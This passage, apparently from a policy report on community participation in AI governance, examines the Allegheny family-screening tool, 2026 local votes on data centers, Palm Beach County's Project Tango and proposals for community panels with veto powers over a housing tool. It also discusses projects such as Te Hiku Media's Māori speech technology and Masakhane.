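The county describes its process as a model of responsible AI governance. It took four years and included competitive bidding, an outside ethics review and two evaluations. In a 2019 Q&A, the county wrote that community engagement had been "a priority" throughout. It had held six meetings about the project, three of them early on to get feedback from "key external stakeholders". At these meetings, presenters assured people that the tool would not collect new information about families.

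For *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, two researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied how official documents describe participation. They read 22 documents about three American systems, including eight about Allegheny. In each one they looked at five things:

- whether community members speak for themselves, or officials summarize or omit them
- what words officials use for their contribution, such as "feedback" or "opposition"
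- how officials justify the decision
- whether community views appear in the main text or somewhere marginal
- what people are known to have said that the document leaves out

Both researchers coded all 22 documents and settled disagreements by discussion.

In the documents about the tool Allegheny County uses to score families, "community" meant mostly professionals. The county's process evaluation names county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as the people involved. The documents describe the families only as people the county has data about, not as participants.

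The objection about poverty then dropped out of the discussion in stages. The meetings dealt with data collection. The ethics review focused on accuracy and concluded that there were "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". An evaluation in 2024 measured accuracy and racial disparities. The county answered a reasonable question at each stage, but nobody responsible for the official documents asked whether poverty should count as a sign of risk. Even if a measure predicts which families the system will later act against, it can still be an unfair reason to investigate them.

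The questions about disparities mattered. The researchers cite an independent analysis by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. Hotline workers reduced the gap to 9 percent by using their judgment. But a smaller racial gap would not satisfy someone who thinks the county should not score poverty at all.

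The documents in the study show only what officials wrote down, so parents may have raised the objection at a meeting without anyone recording it. Advocacy groups may also have raised it for them. All eight Allegheny documents came from the county or people it commissioned, and the evidence that families object to scoring poverty comes from separate research by Brown and colleagues. Vaithianathan, a co-author of that research, was also the lead author of the county's report on developing the tool. Someone connected with the project had therefore probably heard the objection, which makes its absence from the official documents harder to excuse.

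The researchers argue that record-keeping filters out refusals because agencies decide in advance what kinds of input to record. The Allegheny documents fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the county never invited the families. Better forms would help only in the first case.

In Detroit, another of the three cases, a recorded refusal also failed. The police signed a contract for facial recognition software in 2017 without public input or council approval. Opponents then organized for years and testified that the technology was racially biased, but the city council voted in September 2020 to extend the contract. The testimony is on the public record, but it didn't change the vote or the terms of the council's debate.

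In Oakland, California, the police can't acquire surveillance technology without the city council's approval. Before voting, the council must consider advice from a privacy commission and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council can therefore reject a technology before the police acquire it, but the commission can only advise. The commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents they had requested.

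### Voters reject data centers

Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Their neighbors may have to live with the noise and the demand for water and electricity even if they never use AI. But unlike the families in Allegheny, many of them can put a proposed data center to a public vote.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them. That count comes from Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a report for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. The 40 results break down as follows:

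| What voters did | Binding measures | Advisory measures |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a limit or a statement of opposition | 25 | 2 |
| Rejected a permission or a statement of support | 6 | 7 |

The binding limits included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses. The permissions that voters rejected included four proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. Officials don't have to follow the nine advisory votes, so not all 40 results limit development.

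The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments, including data centers. Six local votes earlier in the year had also all gone against data centers, and three more were due in December.

Towns where people welcome a data center, or don't care, have little reason to hold a vote, so these results don't show that 40 out of 41 American towns would reject one. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), from the lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies, reports that, by Ballotpedia's September count, residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Organizing also has limits. Campaigners who wanted a statewide ban in Ohio on data centers above 25 megawatts failed to collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July.

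Still, collecting signatures takes a lot of work, and people did it dozens of times. Ballotpedia also counted 42 attempts through early October to recall a total of 80 local officials over data centers. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, suspects that residents often turned to these methods because the ordinary planning process seemed closed to them or because they didn't know it existed.

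### Project Tango

Sanchez's example is Project Tango, a data center planned for a 202-acre site beside the Arden community in Palm Beach County, Florida. The project helps explain why people might stop trusting public hearings, although it was not one of the 41 ballot measures.

The county had approved development on the site in 2016 and enlarged it in January 2024 without controversy. In December 2025 the project appeared on the county commissioners' consent agenda, which is for quick items nobody expects to dispute. By then residents had realized how large the data center would be, and they demanded "the real information". Shore (2026), in *Residents wanted 'real information' on Project Tango*, describes secret meetings, messy voting procedures and a beneficiary nobody would name. The project manager said the developer had met every transparency requirement, but as of October 2026 the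 public still didn't know which company would use the building.

For a while the hearings seemed to work. County staff recommended approving the project with a long list of conditions, but the zoning commission voted against it on July 2. On July 15, after a hearing of about 12 hours, the county commissioners also rejected it, five to one. According to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center* (2026), the rejected application was for a 1-million-square-foot data center.

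But the commissioners had denied it "without prejudice" (Hoffman, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango AI data center*), so the owner could try again. Construction on the site also continued because the 2016 approvals were still valid (Lopez, 2026, *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*).

On October 7 the county's zoning director, Wendy Hernandez, approved a change to the existing plan without a vote by the commissioners. The change raised the permitted data center space from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet, according to *Project Tango grows* (Engelhardt, 2026). The landowner, PBA Holdings, got permission for about 70 percent of the space that the commissioners had refused in July.

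Nine days before that approval, the company's lawyer warned the county in a letter of "potentially catastrophic financial liability" if staff demanded more than the zoning code required, and told Hernandez that she could be personally liable. The company particularly objected to requests for studies of noise, vibration and heat, the effects neighbors would most want to know about. Engelhardt (2026) later made the letter public in *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*.

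The timing doesn't prove that the threat worked. Staff had already concluded in July that the larger project met the zoning rules, so they might have approved the smaller one anyway. Hernandez also attached conditions that the company found unacceptable. But the letter shows that residents who could persuade elected commissioners at a hearing still faced a landowner that could point to rights it had held for years and threaten to sue. In late November, a repeat of the public hearing was approaching.

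### What a yes-or-no vote can't settle

A ballot has advantages over a hearing. Sanchez points out that each voter is registered and votes once, whereas AI has made it easy to flood a planning department with comments that look like residents' own. Sanchez also cites a study of 115 California cities that found the people who spoke at public hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own homes than their neighbors. The electorate may well be more representative of the community.

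However, a ballot can't easily deal with details. Residents might accept a data center only if it is quiet at night and uses recycled water, but a vote on whether to ban data centers gives them no way to say so. Many of the measures use a threshold of 25 megawatts of peak demand, which would stop a quiet 26-megawatt data center and allow a noisy 24-megawatt one.

The result of a vote can also be hard to interpret. Harwood's voters may have wanted data centers, or they may have thought the proposed review would burden other businesses. Officials trying to write a better rule can't tell from the count which it was.

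Some campaigners wrote details into the measure itself. In Grove City, Ohio, according to Sanchez, 55 percent of voters approved a requirement for a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. The measure also set standards for a project's effects on the community. In Perry, Ohio, developers of very large data centers must now give the community financial guarantees to qualify for certain tax incentives. Conditions like these are more useful than a bare "no", but the petitioners chose them, and most voters had no part in drafting the measures. In Arnstein's terms, voters had power over the decision, though they could only accept or reject the whole package.

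A ballot can also come too late for residents to negotiate a project's details. If residents had been able to question Project Tango's noise and water use in 2025, some might have accepted it under strict conditions. But after months of feeling misled, neighbors wanted the project canceled. A referendum may be the best way for people to stop a project they distrust, but negotiating a good project takes meetings, technical advice and a developer with a reason to compromise.

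### Who could say no, and when

The cases differ most clearly in who had the authority to refuse:

| Case | Who could say no | When | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | The Participation Council could advise it, and the alderman could order it | The council advised after two years of development, and the alderman acted after the pilot | The city changed the model after the council's advice and ended the project 20 months later |
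| Allegheny tool | County officials, but not the families it scores | Before and after launch | The tool went into use, and the objection about poverty is missing from the official documents |
| Data center ballots | Local voters | Usually before construction | Binding in 31 of the 40 votes that favored limits |
| Project Tango | County commissioners, after hearing from residents | Ten years after the first approvals | Commissioners refused 1 million square feet, and staff later approved nearly 700,000 |

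Both authority and timing mattered. Amsterdam's council objected before the system processed any live applications, but it could only advise. Palm Beach County's commissioners could refuse the expansion, but by then the landowner already had permission to build. The town bans are stronger because voters made the rules themselves, in some places before any developer had acquired rights. The bans may still not last, since courts can strike down local rules and some governments have already moved to override local review of AI infrastructure.

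Ballots also suit some communities better than others. People who live near a data center can win a local election because they may be most of the electorate. Amsterdam had about 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, a small minority of the city's population. Parents under investigation for neglect are fewer still, and many voters would have little sympathy for them. In a referendum, voters could easily have approved Smart Check or the Allegheny tool by a wide margin over the objections of the people it scored. Minorities like these need a right that does not depend on winning a majority.

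Not every refusal should be final. Fifteen council members may misjudge what 35,000 people want, and stopping a tool can leave an older, unfair system in place. A town that bans a data center may push it into the next town, whose residents had no vote. An organization can have good reasons to overrule a refusal, but it should explain them to the people who refused and tell them what it will do about the problem they identified.

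The housing department could apply the test before its first interview by writing down what it would do if most applicants told it not to use the tool. If it would finish the tool anyway, applicants need to know that before deciding whether to spend an hour improving the scoring rules or take their objection to the city council.

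## What would a lasting partnership require?

A housing department that tells applicants in advance how it would treat a refusal is honest with them, but it still makes every decision itself. In a lasting partnership, applicants would hold agreed powers over the tool from the first discussion of the problem until the department stops using it. They would not need the same power throughout, since most would want a strong say over whether software ranks them at all but few care how engineers store the data.

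### Authority after launch

Designers know a good deal about involving people before a launch, but much less about how those people can keep any authority afterwards. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes *methods*, which bring people into design, from *infrastructure*, which lets them exercise authority once a system is running. For example, a workshop is a method, while a council that can reject a software update is infrastructure. Without such infrastructure, control returns after launch to whoever built or commissioned the system, and the earlier workshops serve to justify deploying it.

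The essay describes two attempts to build institutions of this kind, which its author calls "early-stage experiments, not established models".

The Malawi Voice Data Commons is a telephone service for reporting emergencies. Someone who sees floodwater rising could call a toll-free number and describe it in Chichewa, Chitumbuka or Chiyao. According to NYU Tandon's *The New Commons Challenge proves the power of data collectives*, local servers pick out urgent keywords and alert responders, while New York University's computers do the slower speech recognition at off-peak hours. The team intends community councils to oversee data practices, model updates and deployment decisions.

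The recordings will also become training data for other language technology. A caller watching a flood can't stop to consider whether strangers should train a model on the call, so the councils would have to settle that question beforehand on callers' behalf.

How much authority the councils have will depend on the other partners, which include the government of Malawi and the nonprofit Ushahidi. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* also lists the UN Development Programme and the Mozilla Foundation. If a council rejects a model update, one of these organizations or the university has to carry out the decision. A $100,000 award pays for the pilot, and the councils will need more money after the award runs out.

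The other experiment is in the Philippines, where the essay's author is working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative. Communities there are meant to control how anyone digitizes and uses their traditional knowledge. Here the earliest decision may matter most, because a community can't make a remedy or ritual secret again once it is in a dataset.

### Five stages and a missing sixth

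In *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) divide a project into five stages: framing the problem, designing the system, building it, launching it and maintaining it. Citizens, specialists and developers share the decisions at each stage.

The model was based on a review of 76 sources and four three-hour workshops in Montréal in early 2024. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates. One wanted "the communities who will live with the outcomes" to have more of the decision-making power. Participants also wanted repeated meetings where people without technical training could learn about AI as they went, privacy rules that fit local customs, and budgets that covered the costs of taking part.

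As the researchers acknowledge, the workshops included no lay citizens, so professionals designed this model of community power without community members. Nobody has yet tested it on a working system or established what it costs. The model is a useful checklist, but it provides little evidence that partnerships work.

It also leaves two practical gaps. Retirement appears only as one possible result of maintenance, and the model recommends vetoes and shared decisions without specifying which decisions need which. Mushkani's later thesis narrows the second gap. It puts a checkpoint at the end of each stage, lists the documents a city must produce to pass it, and gives grounds for stopping. Applied to the housing tool, with retirement added and a definite power at each stage, the scheme could look like this:

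| Stage | Decision still open | Applicants' power |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whether to use software at all, and what it may never do | Veto, which only the city council can override |
| Design | Which facts about a family count, and which product to buy | Joint decision |
| Building | How many errors are acceptable, and for whom | Joint decision on the limits, advice on the engineering |
| Launch | Whether a trial becomes normal practice | Veto, with the same override |
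| Maintenance | Updates, repairs and new uses | Joint decision on anything that changes rankings, advice on the rest, and a right to pause |
| Retirement | When to stop, and what happens to the data and to families still waiting | A right to force a decision, and a veto over reuse of the data |

To use the veto sensibly at the framing stage, applicants need to know what is wrong with the present waiting list, what else the department could do about it and at what cost, and how similar tools have failed elsewhere. They also need a written charter stating what the tool is for and what the city may not use it for. Mushkani would require this charter before design begins. If applicants reject the project, it stops unless the city council overrides them in a public vote and gives its reasons.

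Letting elected officials override a community panel's veto is a compromise. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on surveillance and autonomous weapons, argues that affected populations should hold veto authority directly because advisory consultation can't adequately represent what they know. The argument is persuasive for weapons, but voters can't remove a panel of housing applicants, and the panel's veto might preserve an old waiting list that treats other families badly. Mushkani and colleagues did not examine how community vetoes would fit with an organization's other duties. Officials who override a veto have to take responsibility in public, which is harder than ignoring fifteen interviews.

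During design, applicants and the department choose the scoring rules together. Seeing how each proposed formula ranks the same ten invented families would help most people do this far more than a list of variables would. If the two sides can't agree, a mediator can try to bring them together, but which rules apply in the meantime matters more than who mediates. The department has to negotiate if the existing rules stay in force, as they did under Philadelphia's Model Cities veto, but it has little reason to settle if it may go ahead while talks continue.

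Engineers do most of the building, but the people a tool will misjudge should have a say in how many mistakes it may make. Applicants and the department should agree on the limits before anyone sees test results. Otherwise the pressure to finish will tend to push the limits up to whatever error rate the tool achieved. Applicants then need error rates broken down by group, such as people who work irregular shifts. Disputes at this stage are often factual, so an independent tester can settle many of them. Under Mushkani's scheme, a tool does not go to trial if its errors are unacceptable for a particular group or if outsiders can't audit it.

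A trial shows how the tool affects real applicants. Before voting on a full launch, the panel would need to know which applicants the tool ranked higher or lower, what people complained about, how often staff overrode the score, and whether anyone used the tool for something outside the charter. The trial should end on a fixed date unless both sides agree to extend it, so that the tool doesn't become permanent without a decision.

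Individual applicants also need a way to complain without going through the panel. Mushkani lists four kinds of challenge: to a misleading public statement, to a particular result, to a use beyond the agreed purpose, and to the system as a whole. The panel shouldn't judge individual cases, but it should see patterns across them, because twenty similar appeals may point to a fault in the tool.

During maintenance, the department would announce each significant update in advance and show how it would change the rankings. If applicants objected, it would keep using the last version both sides had accepted. The thesis gives affected people less power at this stage than the table does. Its citizen panels can block a project at the framing stage, but after launch they mostly *recommend* a pause, although the thesis elsewhere mentions "pause authority". A panel that can only recommend would lose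 its power to block just as the tool began to affect people.

### Who sits on the standing body

Exercising these powers requires an organized body, which people on a waiting list don't have. Mushkani proposes standing panels of 12 to 18 voting members. The city would select most of them by lottery, adjusted so that the panel reflects the population, and reserve a few seats for organizations. City staff would advise without voting, and an independent person would run the meetings.

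Open meetings, the obvious alternative, tend to attract an unusual group of people. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (Martin and Venugopal, 2026), the study of 115 California cities that Sanchez cites, matched speakers at more than 25,000 council meetings to voter records. About one registered voter in a thousand speaks in a given year. Of the matched speakers, 62 percent were white and non-Hispanic, compared with 46 percent of other registered voters. The gaps in sex and home ownership were much smaller, about five and four percentage points. The comparison leaves out residents who aren't registered to vote, including noncitizens, so it doesn't measure how far speakers differ from all the people a city serves.

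The study also found that the 27 percent of speakers who appeared at more than one meeting made 62 percent of all appearances. Regular attendees may know the issues better than anyone, but an official who hears the same people every month can mistake their views for the community's.

Making meetings easier to attend is worthwhile, but it doesn't seem to make the speakers more representative. When cities stopped letting people speak by video or telephone, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Cities where more people spoke had a smaller gender gap in representation, but a larger age gap and about the same racial gap.

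One problem is that AI researchers usually recruit participants through people they already know. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 AI projects and interviewed five researchers about how they found participants. In most projects, the researchers did the recruiting themselves, most often through organizations such as charities and advocacy groups. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Cold outreach was less reliable. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration.

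Personal contacts help partly because people have reasons to distrust strangers from a university. One interviewee said researchers always work "in the wake of" whatever their university has already done to a community. But the same person warned that relying on familiar contacts means "talking to the same people with the same interests". Another left out a whole group because including it could have added years of paperwork, and regretted doing so. The interviews cover only the researchers' side, and Kim and colleagues found their own interviewees among researchers they already knew.

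The housing department has an advantage over all these researchers because it holds a list of nearly everyone the tool will rank. It can invite several hundred applicants at random and draw a balanced panel from those who accept. Shelters and tenant groups can help it find people missing from the list, such as families who gave up on the application form. These organizations see many cases, so they should have a few seats on the panel, but not enough to outvote the applicants.

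Even a well-chosen panel can miss a small group, just as fifteen interviews can. If the city drew 18 members purely at random, the panel would have a 40 percent chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5 percent of applicants. The panel therefore needs complaint records and a budget for interviewing people outside it. It also needs fixed terms, so that the same dozen people don't permanently speak for everyone on the waiting list.

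Housing applicants would pose some unusual problems as members. They leave the waiting list when they get a home, so a rule that members must be on the list would remove people just as they became experienced. Members who get a home could instead serve out a two-year term. Applicants would also be helping to write the rules for the waiting list they are on, and criticizing a department that might become their landlord. The city would have to keep members away from individual cases and guarantee that nothing they say can affect their own applications.

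### When members are tired or disagree

A longer partnership takes more time from people who often have little. Mushkani suggests quarterly meetings, with extra ones when complaints accumulate or the city wants to use a system for something new. This would spare members much routine business, but a bad update could run for almost three months before anyone discussed it. Letting any three members call an urgent meeting would reduce that risk. A city could also have one panel oversee several related tools, instead of asking the same families to join a new committee for each.

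Members will also inevitably disagree with each other, because any housing rule that moves families with young children up the list moves somebody else down. Discussion resolves only some of these disagreements. In one of Mushkani's Montréal studies, 28 residents rated and ranked pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Talking brought their judgments closer together on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others. Mushkani adds that agreement after a discussion can come from fatigue or an unwillingness to dissent as well as from persuasion.

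The panel therefore should not be required to reach consensus. Its members will probably agree more easily on limits, such as never counting a stay in a shelter against a family, than on the exact weight of each factor. On other questions, they can vote and publish the minority's reasons, and Mushkani proposes that cities keep a formal log of such disagreements. A simple majority could still vote to disadvantage a small group, so a proposal that sharply lowers one group's chances should need a larger majority or go to the city council.

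Some disputes within a community predate the project. The OECD.AI essay notes that gender, age and ethnicity influence who takes part and whose views count, and that community control doesn't fix this. Reserved seats, secret ballots and separate meetings for people who won't speak freely in front of their neighbors can help, but an organization that calls a panel "the community" will still be overstating how well the panel represents it.

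### An agreement that binds the vendor too

The community's powers have to be set out in a written agreement, or they will last only as long as the official who granted them stays in the job. The agreement should list who decides what at each stage, what information the department must supply and by when, how disputes will be resolved, and how members join and leave. As in Arnstein's definition of partnership, neither side should be able to change these rules alone.

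A waiting list isn't a legal person and can't sign a contract, so the city may have to put the agreement into an ordinance or have an established tenants' organization sign it. An ordinance is harder for a new housing director to abandon. A tenants' organization can go to court if the city breaks the agreement, but it may not represent applicants well.

The contract with the software vendor matters just as much. Suppose the panel votes to pause the tool and the city then discovers that it has to pay for the full year regardless, or that the vendor has deleted the earlier version. The panel's right to pause would be worth very little. Mushkani's thesis lists terms that would prevent this:

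- The city and independent auditors can inspect the system and its records.
- The vendor can't put the data to other uses without permission.
- Prices for updates, audits and retraining are fixed in advance.
- The city can pause the system or return to an earlier version under stated conditions.
- The contract says how the system ends and what happens to the data.

A city has to negotiate these terms before it signs, which is another reason to set up the panel before choosing a product.

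### What it costs

Partnership costs more than a round of interviews, and some of that cost is easy to estimate. As an illustration, suppose the housing panel has 12 members who each give five hours a month, including reading time:

- 12 members × 5 hours × 12 months = 720 hours a year
- 720 hours × $50 an hour = $36,000 a year

The $50 hourly rate is what Kim and colleagues paid the researchers they interviewed, and there is no good reason to pay applicants less. The total doesn't include facilitation, translation, childcare, travel or technical advice, which could easily double it. A participant in the Montréal workshops said that monthly meetings were sustainable "only if the budget covers childcare and travel".

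This amount is modest for a large city such as Amsterdam, which spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, but it can be prohibitive for a small project. At these American rates, one year of members' pay would use up more than a third of the Malawi project's $100,000 award. Pay rates in Malawi are lower, but the OECD.AI essay reports that the costs of travel, translation and compensation there still exceed a typical budget for developing AI. The essay describes this spending as an investment that reduces the risk of people rejecting the system. That may be right, but nobody seems to have measured how often the investment pays off.

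The expense is a good reason not to give every system its own panel. Mushkani sorts systems into four tiers by their potential for harm. Low-impact tools for internal analysis need only documentation, disclosure within the city and periodic review. Systems that help decide who gets public resources need every checkpoint, independent audits and a way to appeal. The city needs special authorization to use systems close to law enforcement, and may decide to ban them. The thesis is about AI in public space, but by the same logic a tool that ranks families for housing would need every checkpoint, audits and an appeal process, while one that schedules elevator repairs would not.

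Paying community members can also create problems for them. Each member of the housing panel would receive $3,000 a year, which could count as income and reduce a family's benefits or even change its place on the list. The city should check this before it recruits anyone and, where the rules allow, offer exemptions or other forms of support.

If the department decides each year whether to renew the panel's budget, it can get rid of a difficult panel without breaking any promise in the agreement. Funding the panel for the full length of the vendor's contract would remove that temptation.

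### Advice the panel can trust

Twelve housing applicants won't be able to judge a scoring model from documents alone. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), six people, including staff from civil society groups, a city and an ombudsman's office, mapped how the city governs an automated system called Avola. One participant from the ombudsman's side said the public register of algorithms gave "the illusion of explanatory power". Ombudsmen were more interested in how the system affected citizens than in how it worked, and the applicants probably would be too.

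The panel therefore needs its own technical adviser, who would turn a question such as "does this hurt people who are paid in cash?" into a test and explain the result. The panel should choose the adviser and be able to dismiss them, because someone who depends on the department for future work may hesitate to call its tool a failure.

An adviser can also reduce the problem of trade secrets by signing the nondisclosure agreement so that panel members don't have to. The adviser can then inspect the vendor's confidential material and publish their conclusions without revealing the code. The vendor shouldn't be able to veto those conclusions.

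### Who controls the data

A community that can stop a tool may still lose control of the information it supplied. The best-known rules for preventing this come from the movement for Indigenous data sovereignty and go by the name of the CARE principles:

- *Collective benefit*: the community as a whole should gain from its data.
- *Authority to control*: the community governs how others collect and use the data.
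- *Responsibility*: people who work with the data answer to the community for what they do with it.
- *Ethics*: the community's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

Privacy law mainly protects individuals. Under the CARE principles, a community has a say even when no individual's privacy is at stake, for example when a company wants to train a model on anonymous recordings of traditional stories.

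To control its data, a community has to be able to keep track of it. The first global standard for recording where Indigenous peoples' data came from took effect in November 2025, according to the Native Nations Institute's *U of A, NYU and Harvard experts lead process…* (2025). These records won't stop misuse, but they make it much easier for a community to show that a dataset contains its material.

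These principles fit some communities better than others. Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations' Data Needs* argues that tribal nations should govern how others collect, store, interpret, share and use their data. A tribal nation has a government that can do this, but housing applicants do not, and most would not want twelve of their neighbors looking through their income records. For them, community control should mean control over the rules on how long the department keeps the data, who else may see it, and whether fraud investigators can use something a family disclosed to get a home.

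Authority can rest with a *data trust*, in which trustees make decisions on a community's behalf, or a *commons*, in which the community decides for itself. The OECD.AI essay favors commons and cites the economist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems well. But people who share an irrigation system usually know each other and expect to be neighbors for years, whereas people on a waiting list are strangers who hope to leave it soon. A trust with panel members among its trustees may suit them better.

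### Pausing without causing harm

People could die if decisions in an emergency had to wait for a committee. The Malawi service shouldn't have to hold back a flood warning until a village council has met, and pausing the service during a flood could do more harm than leaving a known fault in place.

But people can make most of the decisions about an emergency system between emergencies. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, spent a year designing two prototypes with participatory methods. One predicts which household supplies families in different parts of Nepal will need after a disaster, and the other helps Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon check rumors about COVID-19 by text message. A council in Malawi could likewise decide in advance which keywords should trigger an alert, who receives it and how long anyone keeps the recording.

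The agreement can let staff act alone for a short time in an emergency that nobody foresaw, but not to meet a vendor's deadline. The change might lapse after 14 days unless the panel approves it, and staff would have to explain what they did. The time limit matters because, as the OECD.AI essay warns, some decisions only *seem* urgent to the people building a system.

The housing department has an easier case. If a fire leaves two hundred families homeless, caseworkers can place them without changing the scoring tool. If the panel pauses the tool, the department can return to its earlier procedure, provided it has kept enough trained staff. It should test that fallback once a year, because many organizations could find that they can no longer carry out a pause they promised.

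A pause also needs a way to end. The panel should say what must be fixed before the tool can be used again, and the department should have a deadline for responding. If the deadline passes, the question should go to the city council so that neither side can get its way by doing nothing.

### A funded exit

Projects often end because funding runs out or people leave, whether or not the community is ready. Three of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm useless. One interviewee said there was "not a ton of funding available for maintenance of systems". The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *Collective action in localised humanitarian AI* (2026) asks who decides,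 and who holds the AI, after the project ends.

The answer should be in the original agreement, with money set aside for it, because a team that is closing down has little left to spend and less reason to spend it on former participants. For the housing tool, the reserve would have to cover several jobs:

- telling every family on the list what will replace the tool and whether its place will change
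- running the old and new procedures side by side for a few months to catch families who fall between them
- deleting the data or transferring it on terms the panel has approved, and having an outsider confirm this
- paying the panel and its adviser until that work is finished

If the two sides disagree about the data, nobody should use it until they settle the dispute. The hardest case is a vendor that goes bankrupt, since its creditors may want to sell applicants' records. The contract can reduce this risk by requiring that the records stay on the city's own servers and that the vendor keep no copy.

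A partner that can't commit to staying can still plan to leave responsibly. For example, a university team with two years of funding could build a system simple enough for a tenants' organization to run, train two of the organization's members to run it, and reserve the final six months for the handover. If the organization doesn't want to take over the system, the team should plan to shut it down while there are still staff to do so.

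## What have longer partnerships achieved?

Longer partnerships have built speech recognition for Māori, translation systems for dozens of African languages, news alerts for activists and a more even way to distribute donated food. At least one community has also kept its data away from companies that wanted it. It is much less clear whether these partnerships did better than ordinary projects would have, because hardly any had a comparison group.

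In four longer partnerships, who controlled the project later depended a lot on who had started it. A Māori broadcaster and a network of African researchers each started their own project, activists and academics started a third together, and university researchers ran the fourth with a food charity.

### Te Hiku Media's speech technology

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster and technology organization in the far north of New Zealand. It was founded in 1990 and is collectively owned by five iwi, or tribes, according to the national public broadcaster RNZ (2024). A community organization was therefore running the speech project, so nobody had to invite the community into it. Te Hiku also wanted to use the result itself, to speed up the transcription of its decades of recordings of native speakers.

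Te Hiku's research money came from a treaty claim, not a technology company. In 1986 a tribunal that hears claims under the Treaty of Waitangi agreed that the Māori language was a *taonga*, or treasure. Four years later the New Zealand Māori Council lodged a claim to protect the Māori interest in radio frequencies. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) explains that a treaty claim over the frequencies used for 4G phones eventually paid for Te Hiku's speech recognition research. Arnstein's residents in Philadelphia had a similar advantage, because they too could pay their own staff.

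In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and labeled more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that Te Hiku built the first automatic speech recognizer for the language from this data and began using it on the archive. The system now reaches 92 percent accuracy in Māori and 82 percent in bilingual speech, according to Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026).

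The community then had to decide who else could have the recordings. Researchers usually publish such data for anyone to use, so the community had to act deliberately to keep companies from getting it. According to Birhane and colleagues, the community reasoned that sharing the data would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future through their products. It believed that Māori should build any technology that came from the recordings, and that the technology should primarily benefit Māori.

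Te Hiku put this position into a license named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that contributors keep ownership of their data and that the license forbids uses such as discrimination and surveillance. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says outside partners have to accept the license too. So the refusal was selective, since Te Hiku works with outsiders who accept its terms.

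Other holders of recordings can set terms as well. In September 2024, RNZ published conditions for access to recordings. The conditions ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed. They also called for a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names that people no longer use. A general accuracy figure could easily hide mistakes of that kind.

Te Hiku's refusal kept others from using its recordings and gave it something to bargain with, but a license on one archive can't stop a company from finding Māori speech elsewhere. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on audio from the web, and its researchers listed about 1,400 hours of audio labeled as Māori in the training data.

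The project has lasted at least eight years, with permanent staff rather than an occasional panel. By 2024, nine of the eleven people doing its data science were Indigenous. In 2019 Te Hiku won government funding for Papa Reo, a platform to help smaller Indigenous communities build their own language tools. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as a seven-year program and the only one of its kind that a university doesn't lead. Seven years from 2019 is 2026, so Te Hiku may soon find out how much of the work can continue without that grant.

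A newer Māori project shows how fragile funding can be. Keegan, a university researcher, has a Māori text-to-speech model but has held back from releasing it and is discussing its guardianship with three iwi. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

### Masakhane's open membership

Masakhane is an online community that researches language technology for African languages. Its early translation project had more than 400 participants from over 20 countries. Anyone could join, with or without technical training, and nobody was assigned a fixed role, so a participant might supply sentences in their own language one month and train a model the next. Members voted on the agendas for public meetings and could object to or veto others' proposals.

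The participants in this project were the team, so it makes little sense to count how often the team went back to them. Kim and colleagues list it among the few projects in their review that had no clear division between researchers and participants.

The project produced 46 translation benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Each benchmark is a trained model with a score that later researchers can try to beat. The community's own paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto and colleagues, 2020), reports that people also judged the translations for about a third of the languages. Those judgments matter because much of the available text came from Jehovah's Witness publications. A model can score well on religious text and still translate a clinic's instructions badly, and a speaker of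 the language will notice errors that don't show up in an automatic score.

The community went on to other work, including a 2021 dataset for recognizing the names of people, places and organizations in ten African languages.

Masakhane chose openness, while Te Hiku chose a restrictive license. Birhane and colleagues point out that a company with far more computing power can use Masakhane's datasets to improve its own products and owe the speakers nothing. It may even come to be seen as the authority on African languages. But a restrictive license would also have hindered students in places like Lagos and Nairobi, the people Masakhane wanted to bring into the field. Te Hiku, a small broadcaster with one language and its own archive, can also guard its data more easily than Masakhane's 400 volunteers, who work with dozens of languages.

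### News alerts for activists

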